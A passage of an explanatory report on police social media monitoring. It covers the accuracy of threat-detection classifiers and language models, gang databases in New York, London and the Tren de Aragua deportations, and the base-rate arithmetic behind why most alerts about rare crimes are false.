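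Even people found this difficult. Two social work students who labeled the same tweets reached an agreement score of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also noticed that aggressive tweets often followed tweets mourning someone who had been shot. Knowing what someone has been going through therefore helps in judging their posts.

Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, built that idea into a larger system. They used 4,936 tweets by Barnes, by the people she communicated with most and by similar users. Social work researchers labeled 329 tweets as aggression, 734 as loss and 3,873 as other. Young people from the same or neighboring parts of Chicago helped interpret the language and settle disagreements. "Aggression" covered insults, threats, bragging, constant watchfulness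 for danger and challenges to authority, so a tweet could be labeled aggression without threatening anybody.

To teach the system how the community used words, the researchers gathered about a million unlabeled tweets from 279 people in the same social network. A program represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, which it adjusted until words that appeared in similar contexts had similar lists. In this community, "thirsty" can mean eager, and one tweet used it to describe a friend who was ready to kill someone. A classifier using word meanings learned from Twitter in general missed the aggression in that tweet, but one using meanings learned from this network detected it.

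The researchers compared several sources of word meanings using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-score is low if either precision or recall is low. For aggression, the classifier scored 29.0 out of 100 with word meanings learned from general Twitter and 37.9 with those learned from the network's own tweets. With word meanings learned from 1.1 million tweets in African American English, it scored 27.3, slightly worse than when it started from random numbers. The useful vocabulary was evidently specific to this network, and tweets that matched its members only by dialect did not supply it. This is a problem for any vendor that hopes to sell one classifier to many cities.

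The system also took account of the author's recent posts. It averaged the word numbers from the author's tweets over the previous 90 days, with more weight on newer ones:

Weight of an earlier tweet = 2^(−days since that tweet / 22.5)

A tweet from 22.5 days earlier counted half as much as one from the same day, and a tweet from 45 days earlier counted a quarter as much. A separate measure followed the author's mood over the previous two days. The annotators supplied 29 words they associated with aggression and 40 they associated with loss, and a program scored the other words in the vocabulary by how similar their usage was to that of these words. If the author had spent two days mourning, the system could take that into account when scoring an angry tweet.

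The last input was the author's relationships. For any two users, the researchers combined all the tweets involving both to give the system some record of how they usually talked to each other.

In one tweet, a user wrote about smoking "on" someone and being very high. The person named was a dead member of a rival gang, and the annotators labeled the tweet as aggression, though an outsider would think it was about marijuana. The version of the system that used context classified the tweet correctly, but the version without context did not.

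| Aggression detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, retrained on the new data | 36.4% | 31.3% | 33.7 |
| Neural network with the network's own word meanings | 35.7% | 41.1% | 38.2 |
| The same neural network plus context | 38.3% | 46.4% | 42.0 |

Across all 4,936 tweets, the best version's rates imply that it would find about 153 of the 329 aggressive tweets, miss 176 and wrongly flag 246 others. About three in five of its alerts would be wrong, but it still did much better than random flagging, which would have a precision of under 7 percent. It did much better on tweets about loss, with 78.8 percent precision and 73.2 percent recall, probably because mourning has stock phrases like "rip" and "miss you" while threats vary more.

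The test was also easier than real use would be. The researchers shuffled the tweets before splitting them into training and test sets, so the system was tested on people, feuds and weeks that also appeared in its training data. A police department would apply it to later posts, including some by people who weren't in the training data and some that used newer slang.

Images help classifiers but also introduce new problems. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on 1,851 tweets with images from a similar network, with no user in both the training and test sets. Combining text and image gave a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.51 for aggression. These figures look better than those of Chang and colleagues, but in this study a tweet counted as aggressive if even one annotator labelled it so. A quarter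 of the tweets did, so flagging tweets at random would have given a precision of about 0.25.

The system for spotting handguns worked well on pictures from Tumblr, where the gun was usually the main subject, but badly on the Twitter users' own snapshots, where a gun might be somewhere in the background. Interpreting a tweet could also require information from outside the picture. When student annotators and local experts disagreed about a tweet, the most common reason was that the locals knew about the person in the photograph, including whether he had since been killed or jailed.

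These classifiers were meant for outreach workers, who read posts by hand to find conflicts they can calm before anyone is shot. With the best version of the 2018 system, a worker could check about 400 tweets instead of nearly 5,000. If a tweet was wrongly flagged, she would spend a minute reading it or perhaps offer a kind word to a grieving teenager. Chang and colleagues left violence prevention organizations to decide whether to involve the police, and listed increased police involvement among the risks of the work. If the same 400 tweets went to the police, officers would receive about 246 that were not aggressive, written by young people they might already be watching.

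### Large language models

A large language model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict which words come next, and can then answer questions about text it has never seen. The simplest way to use one for threat detection is to write it an instruction, called a prompt. For Danny's post, the prompt might define a threat as a statement of intent to harm identifiable people, include his last twenty posts, and ask who the target is, what suggests that he is serious and what else the post could mean.

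This avoids many of the errors made in Corvallis. A capable model should interpret "broken clouds" as weather and a basketball player's talk of murdering another team as talk about winning. Many current models accept images, so the prompt could include the photograph of the game schedule that the alert about Danny left out. They also work in many languages, whereas a keyword system would need a separate list for each.

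Developers can also let the model look things up. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of tools for analyzing publicly available information, describes "agentic" systems, which choose their own tools and reason in repeated steps. Such a system could search for Northgate, find that its basketball team was playing Danny's team on Friday night, and include the game in the alert.

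The other way to use a language model is to tune it on labeled examples. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, did this with three fairly small models, Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2, each with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, or weights. Retraining all of these would take a lot of computing power, so the researchers left the original weights alone and trained a small correction to them:

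New weights = M₀ + M_A × M_B

M₀ is a large table of the model's original weights, and M_A and M_B are two narrow tables that training adjusts. If M₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With the width of eight that Nguyen and colleagues chose, M_A and M_B together hold about 65,000, or 0.4 percent as many. The model keeps its general ability to process language, and M_A and M_B adapt it to what these researchers counted as a threat.

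Threatening texts are hard to collect. The researchers found 915, 606 from a hate speech collection and 309 from a collection of threatening English writing. They mixed these with different numbers of harmless texts, then trained each method on 90 percent of each mixture and tested it on the rest. One mixture had 5,000 harmless texts, and the published scores are enough to work out how many of its test texts each method got right and wrong.

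| Method | Threats found (of 93) | Harmless texts flagged (of 499) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 42 | 15 | 74% | 45% |
| BERT, an earlier language model | 46 | 16 | 74% | 49% |
| Gemma | 47 | 26 | 64% | 51% |
| Llama-2 | 70 | 9 | 89% | 75% |
| Mistral | 75 | 11 | 87% | 81% |

Mistral and Llama-2 found far more of the threats than the older methods did. Gemma did not, so using a large language model does not guarantee better detection. The best models improved much less on false alarms. Mistral flagged 2.2 percent of the harmless texts, compared with 3.0 percent for a method that only counts words. This small difference matters more than it seems to because threats, which made up 16 percent of this test, are far rarer among real posts, where false alarms would outnumber them.

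Mistral's 87 percent precision and the 38 percent that Chang and colleagues reported seven years earlier come from very different tests, so the gap doesn't show how much the software improved. In the Chicago data, the harmless tweets came from the same people as the aggressive ones and used the same slang, often in anger or grief. Nguyen and colleagues drew their harmless texts from posts that other researchers had rated as not hateful, which are much easier to tell from a threat.

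The models may also have succeeded partly by recognizing which collection a text came from. When the researchers replaced the 5,000 harmless texts with 5,000 from a separate collection, which had supplied none of the threats, every method improved. Even plain word counting rose from an F1 score of 56 to 72. The new texts may have been blander, or the methods may have picked up style differences between the collections that had nothing to do with threats.

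All three models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. A current model would probably do better on the same texts, and it could consider the author's earlier posts, which this test did not include. The results suggest that tuned language models can beat word counting by a wide margin at recognizing threatening language, but they don't establish what error rate a police department could expect on its own city's posts.

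### What vendors sell

Vendors offer police more than a verdict on a single post. Logically, a British company, advertises the detection of "high-priority threats, coded behaviour patterns" and signals in many languages, and says its tools help police understand what online talk signals as well as its literal meaning. *8 best social media monitoring tools for law enforcement (2026)* (Dekens, 2026), an article on the website of the NYPD vendor ShadowDragon, describes monitoring tools as using AI to help detect threats in real time. Neither description specifies whether a given alert came from a language model, an older classifier or a list of words. The Brennan Center warned in 2024 that language models might improve these products, or that vendors might merely claim they do.

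A police force buying a product needs to know how often it is wrong on posts like those in its own area, but there is little independent evidence on this. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, demonstrations of the new systems have far outpaced evaluation. Standard benchmarks, tests against deliberate deception and comparisons with human analysts are still largely missing.

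When a language model misreads a post, it can also supply a fluent explanation of why the author is dangerous, and an analyst with forty more alerts waiting may well accept it. A keyword list gives no such explanation, and anyone who opens a false alert for "hop" can see that the post is about beer. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) identify 15 tasks that language models could do for police in England and Wales and 17 risks from using them, with over 40 examples of how they could affect the progress of a case. They think good practice could reduce many of the risks, but that agreeing on it will take effort.

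### Sounding dangerous and being dangerous

Every test described so far compared software with people's judgments of a text, and none tracked what the writers did next. Researchers' definitions of violent posts can also leave out the writer's later conduct. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) presents 30,000 labeled posts from an incel forum, the right-wing network Parler and political discussions on Reddit. To count as violent, a post must involve a threat or actual use of force that is highly likely to result in harm, including psychological harm. A death threat can qualify because of the fear it causes, even if the writer would never carry it out. This definition makes sense for a platform deciding what to remove, but police who want to prevent an attack need to know whether the writer will act.

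How the two questions combine is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who post a real threat go on to attempt violence, and that nobody else does. Then:

Share of flagged authors who will act = precision × 1/100

With a precision of 38 percent, about 4 in 1,000 flagged authors would act. With 87 percent, it would be about 9 in 1,000. Even a model that recognized threats perfectly would reach only 10 in 1,000, because the other 990 people did post a threat but will not carry it out.

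The language models tested so far judge what a post means better than earlier software did. Whether they can predict what the author will do depends on how much the author writes about it. Someone who posts about buying a rifle, choosing a date and studying a building's entrances has left evidence of preparation, and a model that can connect posts written weeks apart would find that evidence far more reliably than a keyword list. The Buffalo attacker wrote posts like these on Discord, but the Pittsburgh attacker wrote almost nothing like them. Posts may also never mention access to weapons, a quarrel at home or a friend who talks the author out of an attack.

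*Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that earlier research using language models to detect violence often treated the models' answers as reliable and overlooked how poorly they interpret offline context and the nuanced language of conflict. Opinions predict action even less reliably than threats do. The Brennan Center's *LAPD Documents Show What One Social Media Surveillance Firm Promises* points out that extremism is not illegal, and that even correctly labeling someone's views as extreme is no evidence that he is planning violence.

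A good language model probably would not have flagged Danny's post, given his earlier posts and the date of the game. If another boy posted the same two sentences when there was no game, and nothing else on his account explained them, the model would be right to flag the post as a threat. Officers would still have to find out whether he meant it, for example by asking his mother whether there is a gun in the house.

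## How people are scored by their accounts and contacts

An officer who cannot tell whether a boy's threat is serious will want to know more about him, such as who his friends are and whether any of them has a criminal record. Monitoring software can collect this information on thousands of people at once, including people who have never threatened anyone. It matches accounts to real people, maps their contacts, infers which groups they belong to, and gives each person a label or a score.

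### Accounts, friends and scores

The simplest way to learn who runs an account is to ask. Los Angeles police officers had orders to collect social media details from every civilian they stopped, according to press coverage listed in the Free Speech Project's *Documents reveal LAPD tracks individuals' social media handles, email accounts* (2021). Otherwise, an analyst or a program can compare names, photographs, friends, and usernames that people reuse across platforms. If another teenager across town shares Danny's name, the software may wrongly file that boy's posts under Danny, and later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

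Vendors also sell maps of people's contacts. Police in Washington, DC, have used software from Voyager Labs, one of the NYPD's vendors. According to StateScoop, the company claims it can search platforms by keyword, identify activists or "disrupters", and then tap into their networks, partly through fake accounts, to learn about their relationships and interests. The company told Los Angeles police that posts and friend lists can predict "extremism", according to records the Brennan Center for Justice obtained through a lawsuit. The center's Rachel Levinson-Waldman called this "guilt by association", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The FBI has contracted with another vendor, Babel Street, which also promised to analyze online relationships, according to the Brennan Center.

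Vendors rarely publish their formulas, but a textbook method called label propagation shows how a friend list can become a score:

New score = (1 − a) × the person's own score + a × the average score of the person's contacts

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the contacts count. Suppose a is 0.5 and Danny's own posts give him a score of 0.10. He has 100 friends online. Two of them are on a police list and score 1.00, and the other 98 score 0.10, so his friends' average score is 0.118 and Danny's new score is about 0.11. A classmate with equally harmless posts and the same two listed friends has only four contacts. His contacts' average is 0.55, and his new score is about 0.33, three times Danny's, because he has fewer friends. The program then repeats the calculation, and the classmate's higher score raises the scores of his other contacts, who may never have met the two listed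 men.

### What a gang profile looks like to a program

Scores can also come from the content of a whole account. In *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter*, Balasuriya, Wijeratne and colleagues (2016) collected 400 profiles they judged to belong to gang members and 2,865 they judged to belong to other people, with up to 3,200 recent tweets from each. They trained classifiers on the words in the tweets, the profile descriptions, the emoji, automatic tags for the profile pictures, and text attached to YouTube videos the users linked to.

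A police emoji next to a pistol emoji appeared in the tweets of 32 percent of the gang profiles and 1 percent of the others. Curse words made up 5.7 percent of the words in gang members' tweets, about five times the usual share on Twitter. Just over half of the gang members had linked to a YouTube video, and about three quarters of the videos concerned hip-hop and its culture. About 12 percent of the members had "rip" or "free" in their profile descriptions, usually to mourn a dead friend or support a jailed one. A follow-up study, *Word Embeddings to Enhance Twitter Gang Member Profile Identification* (2016), used the same features.

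The best classifier that could score every profile had a precision of 88 percent and a recall of 64 percent. That precision holds only for a collection in which 12 percent of profiles belonged to supposed gang members, a far larger share than on Twitter as a whole.

The labels are a bigger problem, because the researchers mostly decided who was a gang member by looking at the profile for guns, cash, hand signs and threatening slang, and did not compare their judgments with court records. They believed any reasonable analyst would agree with them, which may be true. But the classifier learned from much the same signs, so its precision measures agreement with their impressions. They warned that a flagged profile would need extensive evidence from other sources, especially in a police investigation.

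The same study is one of the few that checked who gang members' online contacts are. The researchers expected gang members to follow and retweet one another, so they used those links to look for more members. Most of the accounts they found this way belonged to non-members, who were relatives, hip-hop artists, women or people posting pornographic content. (Women can be gang members too. Gakirah Barnes, whose tweets started the Chicago research on aggression, was one.) Hashtags such as #FreeDaGuys were not much better evidence of membership. Searches for them found 280 profiles that the researchers labeled as gang members' and at least 865 that they did not, many of which apparently belonged to friends, relatives and neighbors.

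### New York's gang database

A gang database is a police list of people labeled as gang members or associates, often without a conviction. The New York City Police Department has kept one, the Criminal Group Database, since 2013. Officers enter people by hand, and social media has become a major source of their evidence.

Until October 2023, a person could be added to the database in two ways. The first required either an admission of membership or identification by two independent sources. A post with words, symbols, pictures or colors that police connected with a gang could count as an admission. The second required two items from a looser list, which included spending time at a known gang location and associating with known members.

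The New York City Department of Investigation's *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2023) describes how officers applied these rules. In December 2022 the database listed 16,141 people. Of these, 99 percent were Black or Hispanic, and 1,689 were under 18 when police added them. Officers cited self-admission 10,326 times, more than any other reason, though that figure combines statements to police with social media posts. The investigators read the files of 494 people and found that officers had sometimes counted a few emoji, or a photograph with known gang members, as an admission.

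An NYPD representative said that writing "Happy Birthday" on a gang member's Facebook page could make someone a "known associate". In several files, being Facebook friends with a gang member was enough. Police needed a second ground to add an associate to the database, such as a link to a "known gang location", but for two minors that location was the public housing where they lived. Under those rules, police could in principle have added a boy because he lived in such housing and wished a neighbor in a gang a happy birthday on Facebook. They could then have counted his own friends as associates of a gang member.

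The NYPD has since tightened the rules and dropped the second route. Its current policy, *Criminal Group Database* (2026), still allows police to add someone based on one admission on that person's own social media account, but posts can no longer keep someone in the database. Police must review minors after two years and adults after three, and must remove them unless they are in custody, on parole or probation, or have an unsealed arrest for a violent, weapons or gang-related crime.

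The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025) found that the files had improved and included screenshots for everyone police had listed because of their own posts. A few officers had still named themselves as one of the two independent sources. The database shrank from 13,989 people in June 2024 to 8,563 in October 2025, which suggests that many earlier entries could not be justified when reviewed.

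### London's Gangs Matrix and Project Alpha

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. It gave each person a harm score and a color of red, amber or green. In late 2017 it listed about 3,800 people, 78 percent of them Black. Officers used social media, including music videos, alongside arrests and other intelligence.

In 2018 the UK's data protection regulator found that the force had broken the law in running the matrix. Officers did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from perpetrators, and some boroughs kept informal lists of people already removed from the matrix. In 2022 the force settled a lawsuit and accepted that it had operated the matrix unlawfully. It retired the matrix in 2024.

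Project Alpha, which the same force started in June 2019, gathers intelligence from social media and has monitored videos of drill, a style of rap. Documents that reached the press in 2022 showed that it was profiling children on a large scale. The regulator could count the people on the matrix, but there is no comparable public record of how many people Project Alpha has profiled or how often the profiles were right.

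### Points for membership of Tren de Aragua

In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport Venezuelans whom it considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) included a checklist of 20 items in six categories. An officer added up the points. A person with eight or more points was classified as a member, six or seven points required a discussion with a supervisor and a government lawyer, and five or fewer were not enough to classify someone as a member.

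| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction for gang activity, or admitting membership to an officer | 10 |
| Written or electronic messages with known members | 6 |
| Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia, logos or dress showing allegiance, seen in person or online | 4 |
| Social media posts showing gang symbols or activity with known members | 2 |
| Group photos with two or more known members | 2 |

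A social media post earned only two points under its own heading, but the same picture could count under several headings. If a man posted a photo of himself in a cap that an officer took for gang dress, alongside two known gang members, it could earn two points as a post, four for the cap and two as a group photo, for a total of eight. As a safeguard, when every point came from symbols and associations, the officer had to consult a supervisor and a lawyer before deciding.

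The safeguard did not apply if the man had also exchanged messages with a member. The messages were worth six points and counted under a different category, so a single post or group photo would bring his total to eight. ASISTA's *Alien Enemies Act Alert* (2025), from an immigrant legal aid group, points out that the messages could apparently be on any topic. On the form's wording, messages about dinner plans with a cousin who was a member would count.

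Symbols were also weak evidence. *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (Sarabia Roman, 2025), a court filing by a lawyer suing the government, includes an October 2023 Border Patrol notice in which agents concluded that Chicago Bulls clothing and tattoos of clocks and roses were typical of Venezuelan culture and not definite signs of gang membership. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the selection by citing "a litany of criteria" (Aspen Public Radio, 2025).

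That March the government sent 238 Venezuelans whom it accused of gang membership to a prison in El Salvador. It gave no public evidence against them, so outsiders cannot tell how many points came from posts. Families of several of them denied that the men had gang ties. In July 2025 El Salvador released the men to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

### A cousin, a classmate and a fan

These systems all rely on the inference that a person who associates with a gang member is likely to commit a crime. This inference depends on five premises.

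1. The account belongs to this person.
2. The online contact reflects a real relationship.
3. The other person really is a gang member.
4. People who have such relationships commit more crime than other people do.
5. They commit enough of it to make this person likely to offend.

Suppose the gang member is Marcus, a twenty-year-old rapper on the police list. His cousin Danny writes "happy birthday" on his page every year and appears with him in a photograph from their grandmother's party. The first two premises are true of Danny, but he did not choose his cousin, and the posts would look the same if he disapproved of everything Marcus did. The fourth premise may hold for young men who spend their evenings together, but a party once a year is poor evidence that Danny and Marcus do.

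Priya sat behind Marcus in chemistry and has not spoken to him for two years. She follows him because she follows nearly everyone from her school. Her name appears in his list of contacts just as Danny's does, but the second premise is false in her case.

Tyler lives two hundred miles away and has never met Marcus, but he links to all the videos, quotes the lyrics and copies the emoji. The second premise is even less true of him, yet a classifier trained on words, emoji and YouTube links would probably score him highest of the three. If Marcus himself was added to the database because of a photograph, the third premise may also be false, and the case against all of them fails.

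### Why police think networks matter

Police have evidence for the fourth premise. In 2018 the NYPD's chief of detectives testified that 90 percent of the people in the database had at least one felony arrest and half had been arrested for robbery, so birthday wishes cannot explain most of the entries. But about 1,700 people had no felony arrest, and for the rest the police already had more informative records than a friend list.

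Better evidence comes from Chicago, where Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto (2015) connected people whom police had arrested together. They found 70 percent of the city's nonfatal gunshot victims in networks that held less than 6 percent of its population, so the rate of injury there was more than thirty times the rate elsewhere. The more of a person's contacts had been shot, the higher that person's risk. Green, Horel and Papachristos (2017) studied 138,163 people in one such network and attributed 63 percent of the 11,123 shootings of its members from 2006 to 2014 to violence spreading from one contact to another.

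Networks predict who will be shot, and the NYPD's best example of using gang information is consistent with this. If somebody shoots a member of one crew, officers who know its rivals can send patrols to the right blocks before a retaliation. They can do this without deciding that any particular teenager is dangerous.

The findings give much weaker support for scoring Danny. The researchers linked people whom police had arrested for the same offense, which is a far stronger tie than following an account, and they mostly predicted who would be a victim. Even in that network, at least 92 percent of people were not shot in those years, so the fifth premise fails for victims and would need separate evidence for offenders.

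In 2013, Chicago police used arrest links of this kind to list 426 people at high risk of being shot. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

### Where a label goes and how it comes off

In New York, every uniformed officer can see the label. When officers look up a name in the Domain Awareness System, the police department's search tool, the results include any gang the database links to that person. The NYPD describes an entry as an investigative lead that does not by itself justify a stop or an arrest.

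Three Black men who sued the city in 2025 allege that officers treat it as more than that. Cogan (2025), the federal judge in the case, summarized their claims in *Memorandum Decision and Order*. One man says that officers stopped a car in which he was a passenger, ran his name, learned of his listing and searched his pockets but not the driver's. They found a pocketknife and held him for twelve hours, and the charge was later dismissed. Another says he learned of his label when a relative saw his picture on a bulletin board outside a police station. All three deny ever belonging to a criminal group.

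None of this has been proved. *NYPD Urges Dismissal Of Racial Bias Suit Over Gang List* (Lowrey, 2025) reports that the city called the suit "highly speculative" and argued that it presupposes that nobody in the database is in a gang. In December 2025 Cogan let the claims against the city proceed but declined for the time being to let the men represent everyone in the database. In 2023 the Department of Investigation had found no evidence that a listing had harmed anyone, but cautioned that people who do not know they are listed can hardly trace a stop to the list.

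Labels seem to matter less in criminal court. Prosecutors told the investigators that the database was of limited use to them because gang membership is not a crime in New York and an entry is not admissible evidence. They may use other proof of membership to show a motive. Community groups feared that the label would affect bail, plea offers and sentences, but the investigation did not confirm this.

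A gang label can carry more weight in immigration cases, where the standard of proof is lower. The NYPD's policy forbids sharing entries for immigration enforcement, though the department may confirm to other agencies in joint gang investigations that someone is listed. Boston's police database, which also assigned points for contact with supposed gang members, became evidence against a young Salvadoran asylum seeker. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the decision against him, partly because that evidence was unreliable.

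People need to know they are on a list before they can try to get off it. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, filed about 550 requests for clients' records from 2018 on, and the NYPD denied about 98 percent of them. The department became more open in late 2022. It also agreed to tell parents when it listed their children, but by October 2025 the investigators found it had not notified any. The department has refused to let minors appeal. California requires police to notify a minor and a parent before adding the child to the state's gang database, show them the evidence and decide any appeal within 60 days.

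The other way to be removed is through regular reviews, which for years were slow and cursory. One New York detective typically had to review 400 to 450 entries a day, or about one a minute, and some reviews were more than five years late. The NYPD now says that none is more than eight days late.

The Venezuelans had far less time. Officers served them a form that ruled out any hearing, appeal or review by a judge. The Supreme Court later required the government to give people enough notice to challenge their removal in court. But they had no right to a free lawyer, and ASISTA expected that most would not find and pay for one in time.

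## Why most alerts about rare crimes are false

Monitoring software that wrongly flags only one harmless post in a thousand can still be wrong about nearly everyone it reports to the police. Threats of murder are so rare that even this small share of harmless posts can outnumber them all.

### How rarity lowers precision

Suppose someone draws one post at random. The chance that it is a real threat and the software flags it is the base rate times the recall. The chance that it is harmless and the software flags it anyway is the share of harmless posts times the false-positive rate. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are real threats, is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

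Precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For the invented classifier that read 1,000 posts, it gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25 percent, the same result as counting the flags.

A vendor can improve a system's recall and false-positive rate, but the base rate depends on how many people make threats and whose posts the police choose to read.

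The Chicago aggression classifier's 38 percent precision was measured on a collection in which one tweet in 15 was aggressive. Chang and colleagues' published results imply a false-positive rate of 5.3 percent. The table's first column applies the classifier's recall and false-positive rate to a million posts, of which one in 1,000 is aggressive. The second column does the same for a far better system looking for something a hundred times rarer. Both columns are illustrations, and only the Chicago recall and false-positive rate come from a real test.

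| | Chicago classifier | Far better system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.4% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Posts of the kind sought, per million | 1,000 | 10 |
| Correct flags | about 460 | 9 |
| Wrong flags | about 53,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The better system finds twice the share of threats and makes about a fiftieth of the mistakes, but its alerts are no more likely to be right, because the rarity of the threats cancels the improvement. At that base rate, half of its alerts would be right only if it wrongly flagged about nine in every million harmless posts.

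The first column may understate the classifier's precision, because ordinary posts about lunch are probably easier to classify than the angry and grieving ones from Chicago. If the classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts a tenth as often, its precision would rise to 8 percent.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, used the same arithmetic to argue against searching databases for terrorist plots. He imagined a billion possible plots a year, one of them real, and a system that wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would raise 10 million false alarms for each real plot, or about 27,000 a day. (Schneier wrote 270,000, ten times what his numbers imply.) The next year, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", according to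 The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008).

### Attackers who post and people who post

The leakage studies are consistent with this. Even if a large share of attackers post warnings, only a small share of the people who post warnings may go on to attack, just as most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play professionally.

The Secret Service's figures for attacks in public places work out to about 36 attackers a year, about eight of whom had posted something concerning online. Suppose that 260,000 Americans a year, about one adult in a thousand, post something equally concerning. That number is invented, but the true one is unlikely to be tiny. Then about 1 in 32,500 people who post such things would go on to attack. Even if all 36 attackers had posted, the figure would be about 1 in 7,200.

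If most attackers post warnings, monitoring could in principle catch more attacks, but that would hardly help an officer decide whether Danny is dangerous. The officer needs to know how many boys post similar things and never attack anyone, and the leakage studies did not count them.

### Starting from a tip

The base rate is much higher among people someone already has reason to worry about. The next table uses the same two systems and changes only the group whose posts they read. The base rates are again invented.

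| Posts examined | Base rate | Precision, Chicago classifier | Precision, far better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody's | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| A network in the middle of a feud | 1 in 100 | 8% | 90% |
| People named in credible tips | 1 in 10 | 49% | 99% |

The better system's alerts go from being wrong 99 times in 100 to being right 99 times in 100, with no change to the software. Someone who reports a post has usually ruled out some harmless ones already. For example, a classmate who knows about Friday's basketball game would not call the police about Danny.

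Critics and defenders of data mining, the search for patterns in large databases, agree more than one would expect on the value of starting with people already under suspicion. Jonas and Harper argue in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that searching for terrorists by pattern wastes money and investigators' time. They conclude from the September 11, 2001 attacks that agencies need to find and combine information about specific suspects. Ted Senator answered such critics in his 2009 paper *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, written while he worked for the defense contractor SAIC. He too says that following the connections of people already known to be risky is often the most effective method.

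Starting from suspects helps only if the suspicion is well founded. A police list that includes people for birthday wishes may have a base rate not much above the neighborhood's. This approach also misses attackers whom nobody has reported, such as the 39 in the Secret Service study whose alarming behavior never came to the attention of anyone able to respond. A department that reads only the posts of people named in tips would miss attackers like these, but it would have far fewer false alarms.

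### A flag as a lead for a human reviewer

Defenders of broad monitoring reply that nobody is arrested on a flag alone. The data mining blog Abbott Analytics (2010) reports that a data miner at the National Security Agency expected to be wrong "99 percent of the time" and thought this far better than guessing at random, which would be right one time in 100 million.

He has a point. In the second illustration, the software cuts a million posts to about 1,009 alerts and raises the share of real threats from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 100. At half a minute each, an analyst could read those alerts in one long shift. The comparison with random guessing is too easy, though. Police who don't monitor everybody follow up tips, so monitoring has to work better than tips do.

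The same analyst would need about 56 shifts to review the Chicago classifier's 53,000 alerts at half a minute each. Half a minute is enough only when the answer is on the screen. If she has to look up the author's earlier posts and find out what Northgate is, at ten minutes an alert, the better system's 1,009 alerts would take her 21 shifts.

She also sees about 111 false alerts for every real one. She may start dismissing alerts on sight, and then she will probably dismiss the real threat too. Or she may defer to the software, assuming that it has detected something and fearing blame if she dismisses a correct alert. Suppose she is good at her job, dismisses 95 percent of the false alerts and passes on eight of the nine real threats. Officers then receive 58 names, of which eight are right. Precision has risen from 0.9 to 14 percent, but six in seven of the people they visit have threatened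 nobody. If she is tired or worried about blame and passes on half of the false alerts, officers receive the names of about 500 harmless people along with the nine real threats.

So human review can make a system with very low precision usable, but its success depends on the reviewers' error rate, which departments would have to measure. They could do this with little effort by adding posts with known answers to the analyst's queue. Without such a test, the fact that a human checks every alert doesn't show whether the checks catch mistakes.

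### A second check

Senator, in a more technical reply, accepts the arithmetic. In his own example, which is close to the second illustration, a classifier that is 99.9 percent accurate screens 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are dangerous, and produces about a hundred false positives for each true one. But he says that no serious designer would build a system with a single stage, and that each stage should pass the riskiest cases to a closer and more expensive check and discard the others.

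The effect of several checks is easiest to see with odds, meaning the number of real threats for each harmless post:

Odds after a check = odds before it × (recall / false-positive rate)

If the checks make unrelated errors, each one multiplies the odds that an alert is right. In the second illustration, the first check leaves nine real threats and 1,000 harmless posts. A second check with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would leave about eight real threats and ten harmless posts, so nearly half of the remaining alerts would be right.

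Senator's full proposal does even better. He assumes that 5 percent of the population belongs to a high-risk group whose members are ten times as likely to be dangerous, and he applies two independent checks to that group, one 99 percent accurate and the other 99.9 percent. If "ten times" means ten times as likely as everyone else, the group of 15 million contains about 1,030 of the 3,000 dangerous people. The first check wrongly flags about 150,000 harmless people and the second reduces that number to 150, while nearly all of the 1,030 remain flagged. About 87 percent of the people on the final list would be dangerous.

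The other 1,970 dangerous people were never in the high-risk group, so neither check examined them. Senator answers that investigators can trace the contacts of those they do find, and that almost every terrorist group of reasonable size would have at least one member on the list. That is a good answer for a conspiracy, but it does not help find a lone gunman, who has no accomplices.

The calculation also assumes that errors are unrelated, which is often untrue in social media monitoring. If the software flagged Danny's two sentences because they sound like a threat, an analyst who reads the same two sentences will tend to agree. A second classifier trained on similar examples may be no better. The most independent checks use information from outside the post, such as a call to the school, where somebody will know about the game. These checks are slower, and asking the school whether Danny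 is dangerous does him some harm in itself.

### One attack against many wasted visits

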